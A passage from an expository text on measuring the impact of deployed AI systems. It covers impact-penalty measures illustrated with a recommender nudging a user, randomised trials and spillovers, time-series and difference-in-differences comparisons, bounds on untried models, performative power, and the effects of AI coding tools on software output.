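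The other reply is to compare abilities instead of outcomes, as attainable utility does. This works surprisingly well for the 60 nudges. Consider the goal of making Ana cancel, with its value discounted by 1% for each nudge still needed. The value is $0.99^{60}$, or about 0.55, before the first nudge and rises to 1 after the 60th. A measure that counts gains as well as losses therefore penalises every nudge, including the 59 that previously went unpenalised. The penalty rises from about 0.006 for the first nudge to 0.01 for the last.

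Relative reachability works less well for Ana's tastes, because it measures the agent's abilities rather than hers. A recommender that can push her tastes in any direction can always return them to any earlier state, so undiscounted relative reachability records no loss. The more control the recommender has over Ana, the less the penalty restrains it. A designer would need to measure whether Ana could return to her old tastes on her own. She may not be able to, even after the company switches the recommender off, if creators have stopped making the videos she used to like.

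## How can a deployed system's impact be estimated without a closest history?

We can't rerun Ana's year without the recommender, but we can compare many people who had one with many similar people who didn't. Evaluators of deployed systems mostly replace the single alternative history with a comparison group or a forecast, and estimate an average effect over many people or many mornings.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome of case $i$ with the system and $Y_i(0)$ its outcome without. Nobody ever observes both. But the average effect,

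$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i(0)],$$

needs only two averages, and these can come from different cases.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which cases get the system. Suppose the delivery firm tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to run the scheduling assistant. Over enough mornings, heavy traffic and urgent orders will be about equally common on days with and without the assistant, so a large difference in average lateness can be attributed to the assistant. The firm doesn't have to rank histories or know what causes traffic.

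The trial's designers do have to decide whether the dispatcher will know in advance when the assistant will be off. The trial is properly randomised either way, but their choice determines whether the baseline is the 9:45 delivery or the 9:00 one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to an AI system and measure how they do. One is that researchers should specify and justify the control condition, which could be no tool, a placebo interface with the AI features switched off, a different tool or standard practice. Researchers should then scope their claims by naming the population, the kind of access, the size of the effect, the study period and the counterfactual.

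Even a well-chosen comparison can understate a tool's effect, because people in the control group can often find an AI tool of their own. Suppose a tool adds 10 points to anyone's score, 80% of the treatment group use it and 30% of the control group use something equivalent. The groups then differ by only 5 points on average. This difference is the effect of being offered the tool, which the guidelines treat as the main result. Dividing it by the difference in usage (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5) recovers the 10 points, provided the offer affects scores only through use of the tool. The developer can also update the system during the study without announcing it.

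The guidelines set a threshold for new causal claims: if there were no real effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one should occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. By the standard formula, a study then needs about 296 people per group instead of 175 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable.

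A trial can't show what the assistant changed on one particular morning, for the same reason that transition probabilities couldn't settle the case of the late van. But a trial can narrow the answer if the assistant changes the rates a lot. Suppose vans are late on 30% of mornings with the assistant and 3% without it. At most 3 of every 30 late vans would have been late anyway, so a late van picked at random had at least a 90% chance of being on time without the assistant.

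### When the system affects people who don't use it

The simplest trials assume that giving the system to one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome. Suppose half of a town's commuters use a navigation app that sends them down side streets. 40% of users get to work on time, and 38% of non-users do too because the main road is emptier. Without the app, only 30% of each group would have been on time.

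A trial that assigned the app at random would find an effect of $0.40 - 0.38 = 0.02$. But the average effect of deploying the app is

$$0.5\,(0.40 - 0.30) + 0.5\,(0.38 - 0.30) = 0.09.$$

A commuter deciding whether to install the app needs the first number, and a town council deciding whether to allow it needs the second. The trial does not measure most of the benefit because its control group lives in a town where the app is already running.

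Spillovers can also give the trial's estimate the wrong sign. If the app clogged the side streets, 32% of users and 20% of non-users might arrive on time. The trial would then find a gain of 0.12, and each commuter would have a good reason to install the app, even though deployment made the town worse off by 0.04 on average.

The usual solution is to randomise whole groups. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend this when nobody can confine a system to particular individuals within a hospital or school. In our example, researchers would give the app to some towns and not others, and compare an average of 0.39 with one of 0.30. This works if few people commute between towns. However, it greatly reduces precision, because commuters in one town share roads and weather, so twenty towns of 10,000 commuters provide much less information than 200,000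 unrelated people would.

Wilder and Zhou point out that many systems allocate a scarce resource, such as a nurse's phone calls. Moving one patient up the list moves another down, so in principle the trial should compare whole populations, but the organisation running the system may have only one. For Ana's recommender, each population would have to be large enough to include the creators who respond to what the recommender promotes, and there may be no second such population.

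### Projecting the past forward

If a trial isn't possible, organisations often compare results before and after launch. Wilder and Zhou describe a hypothetical organisation whose results were already improving before it deployed a system. Its results after deployment are better than before, but worse than expected from the earlier trend.

An interrupted time series replaces the "before" average with a forecast. We fit a trend to the data from before the launch, extend it, and subtract it from what happened:

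$$\hat\tau_t = Y_t - (\hat a + \hat b\, t).$$

Suppose the delivery firm's on-time rate climbs by one point a month, from 70% in the first month to 81% in the twelfth. The firm then launches the assistant, and the rate averages 82% over the next six months. The average for the year before was 75.5%, so in a before-and-after comparison the assistant appears to have raised the rate by 6.5 points. But if the trend had continued, the rate would have risen from 82% in the first of those six months to 87% in the last, averaging 84.5%. Against that forecast, the assistant lowered the rate by 2.5 points.

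The forecast assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed when the assistant launched. If the firm hired three new drivers that week, the estimate of the assistant's impact would include their effect. The trend also can't continue forever, since it would reach 100% in the nineteenth month after launch. The further past launch we estimate, the more the result depends on the curve we chose to extend.

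A comparison group helps with both problems. Suppose a second depot never got the assistant, and its on-time rate rose by 8 points between the same two periods. The first depot's rate rose by 6.5 points, so the estimate is that the assistant lowered it by 1.5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the assistant both depots' rates would have changed by the same amount. If there are many other depots, evaluators can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of those depots whose on-time rate closely tracks the first depot's before the launch.

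Someone still has to judge which depots are similar enough to compare, much as someone has to judge which histories are close in a similarity ordering. But depots have records, so we can check whether two depots' outcomes moved together before the launch. That doesn't prove they would have kept moving together without it.

### Bounds without a trial

These methods need data from after the launch, and a new trial for every model update is rarely feasible. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) calculate the lowest and highest average outcomes that an untried model could have, given existing data and a few assumptions.

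Zhang and colleagues consider a model that alerts a decision-maker to risky cases, when the only available records are from before anyone used it. They assume that people would act as they did before if the model raised no alert, that a correct alert would make the outcome no worse, and that a wrong alert would make it no better. The outcome must also lie between known limits.

Suppose the model warns the dispatcher about deliveries at risk of delay. Of 100 past deliveries, 70 were on time and 30 were late. From the records, we find that the model would have flagged 20 of the 100, 15 that were late and 5 that were on time.

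| Deliveries | Number | On time without alerts | Lowest possible with alerts | Highest possible with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct alert | 15 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong alert | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **All** | **100** | **70** | **66** | **79** |

So with the model, between 66 and 79 deliveries would have been on time. Under these assumptions, the range always includes the original number, here 70, because correct alerts can only raise the number of on-time deliveries and wrong ones can only lower it. Records from before deployment can therefore be used to bound how much the system could help or harm, but not to establish whether it would help or harm. Data from a trial of an earlier model can narrow the range, since some of its alerts will match the new model's.

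Zhang and colleagues tested the method on data from an experiment in which judges saw a risk score from 1 to 6 before setting bail. They kept the real defendants and scores but simulated the decisions and outcomes. The outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher if the defendant appears in court and slightly lower if the judge requires bail.

| New model raises an alert when | Earlier evidence | Defendants flagged | Bounds on the average outcome | Width |
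|---|---|---|---|---|
| score is above 3 | no trial | 28.1% | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 |
| score is above 1 | no trial | 80.2% | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 |
| score is above 1 | trial of alerts above 3 | 80.2% | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 |
| retrained score is above 3 | trial of alerts above 3 | 45.6% | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 |

Without a trial, the bounds widen as the model raises more alerts, because the old records don't cover cases with an alert. An earlier method by Jacob Chen and Michael Oberst, which doesn't use whether an alert is correct, gave widths of 0.281 and 0.802 in the first two rows. Those widths equal the shares of defendants flagged, because any outcome from 0 to 1 remained possible for each flagged defendant. The assumptions about correct and wrong alerts roughly halve the uncertainty.

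The true average fell inside the bounds every time, but Zhang and colleagues wrote the simulation and don't claim that it is realistic. Their method requires knowing which alerts were correct. In bail cases, that means knowing whether a defendant would have missed court if released without bail, which courts never learn about defendants they didn't release that way. When the researchers hid this information, the width in the first row grew from 0.140 to 0.204. Trial data can refute the assumptions but can't prove them. They can fail, for instance, if a judge distrusts the model and does the opposite of what a correct alert suggests.

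Another assumption is that a prediction doesn't change the thing it predicts. This is usually true of a diagnosis, because an X-ray model's output doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia, but it may not be true of a traffic forecast, because drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another route.

### How far a platform can move people

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much of this influence a company has. Number the people who use a platform from 1 to $n$, and let $F$ be a set of actions the company could take, such as changes to its ranking algorithm. Let $z_i$ describe person $i$ now, let $z_i^f$ describe the same person had the company taken action $f$, and let $d$ be the distance between two such descriptions. The company's performative power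 is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i, z_i^f)\big].$$

In words, $P$ is the largest average change that any of the available actions could cause. (The supremum, written sup, is the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if there is no maximum.) Each change is relative to what the company does now, so $P$ doesn't depend on imagining a world without the platform. $P$ measures what the company could do, so a company can have power that it never uses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that investigators can also apply the measure to something a company has already done.

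Because the formula averages distances, changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If a new ranking makes half of the users watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, the average effect is zero but the average distance is ten minutes. An ordinary trial can't always detect this, since each person's behavior is observed under only one ranking. But the difference between the two group averages is never larger than the average distance, so it gives a lower bound on $P$. Since $P$ covers all available actions, testing any one of them is enough to get a lower bound.

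*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) estimated such a bound for online search. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's shopping service in search results, and the case depended partly on how much a result's position affects clicks. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their results at random each time they searched. The researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months.

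Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. When the page also carried adverts or shopping boxes, the combined loss was 66%. The effect looked larger on Microsoft's Bing, but the volunteers used it too rarely for a precise estimate.

These numbers come from a small group, and the experiment rearranged results only on their screens. If Google changed the order for everyone, websites would redesign their pages or buy more adverts, and people who kept finding worse results at the top might stop trusting the ranking. The experiment does not measure those reactions. It was designed to test whether a search engine can redirect a large share of clicks by changing the order of its results, and its evidence is strongest on that question.

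### How far downstream to look

An effect can shrink a great deal between the first outcome and the last. For example, a system may raise a shop's clicks much more than its sales, and clicks matter to the shop only if they lead to sales. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effects of AI coding tools through a series of outcomes like this, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

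The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many other developers at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately. This assumes that the two would have followed the same trend if neither had used the tool. Both groups had similar trends before adoption, which supports the assumption. As a check, the researchers also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

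The tools they studied fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The cumulative effect of using all three was:

| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 30% |

The drop is larger if we start from lines of code instead of commits. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. With the same developers and comparison group, an evaluator who counted lines would report an effect 37 times as large as one who counted releases.

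Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, take a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2} H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

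where $A$ is the code coming in, $H$ is human effort and both start at 1. If $A$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays the same, output grows by 24%. If $A$ grows without limit, output still grows by only 26%.

The size of the coding gain is less certain than the pattern. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and co-authors in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. The tools have improved since then, but people who choose to adopt a tool may be the ones who gain most from it, and matching on past activity doesn't fully remove that difference. The data on releases come from public projects, so they are weak evidence about the software that companies build for their own use.

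The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The usage result comes from comparing one period with another, without a matched comparison group, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that the use of new apps would have fallen without AI tools.
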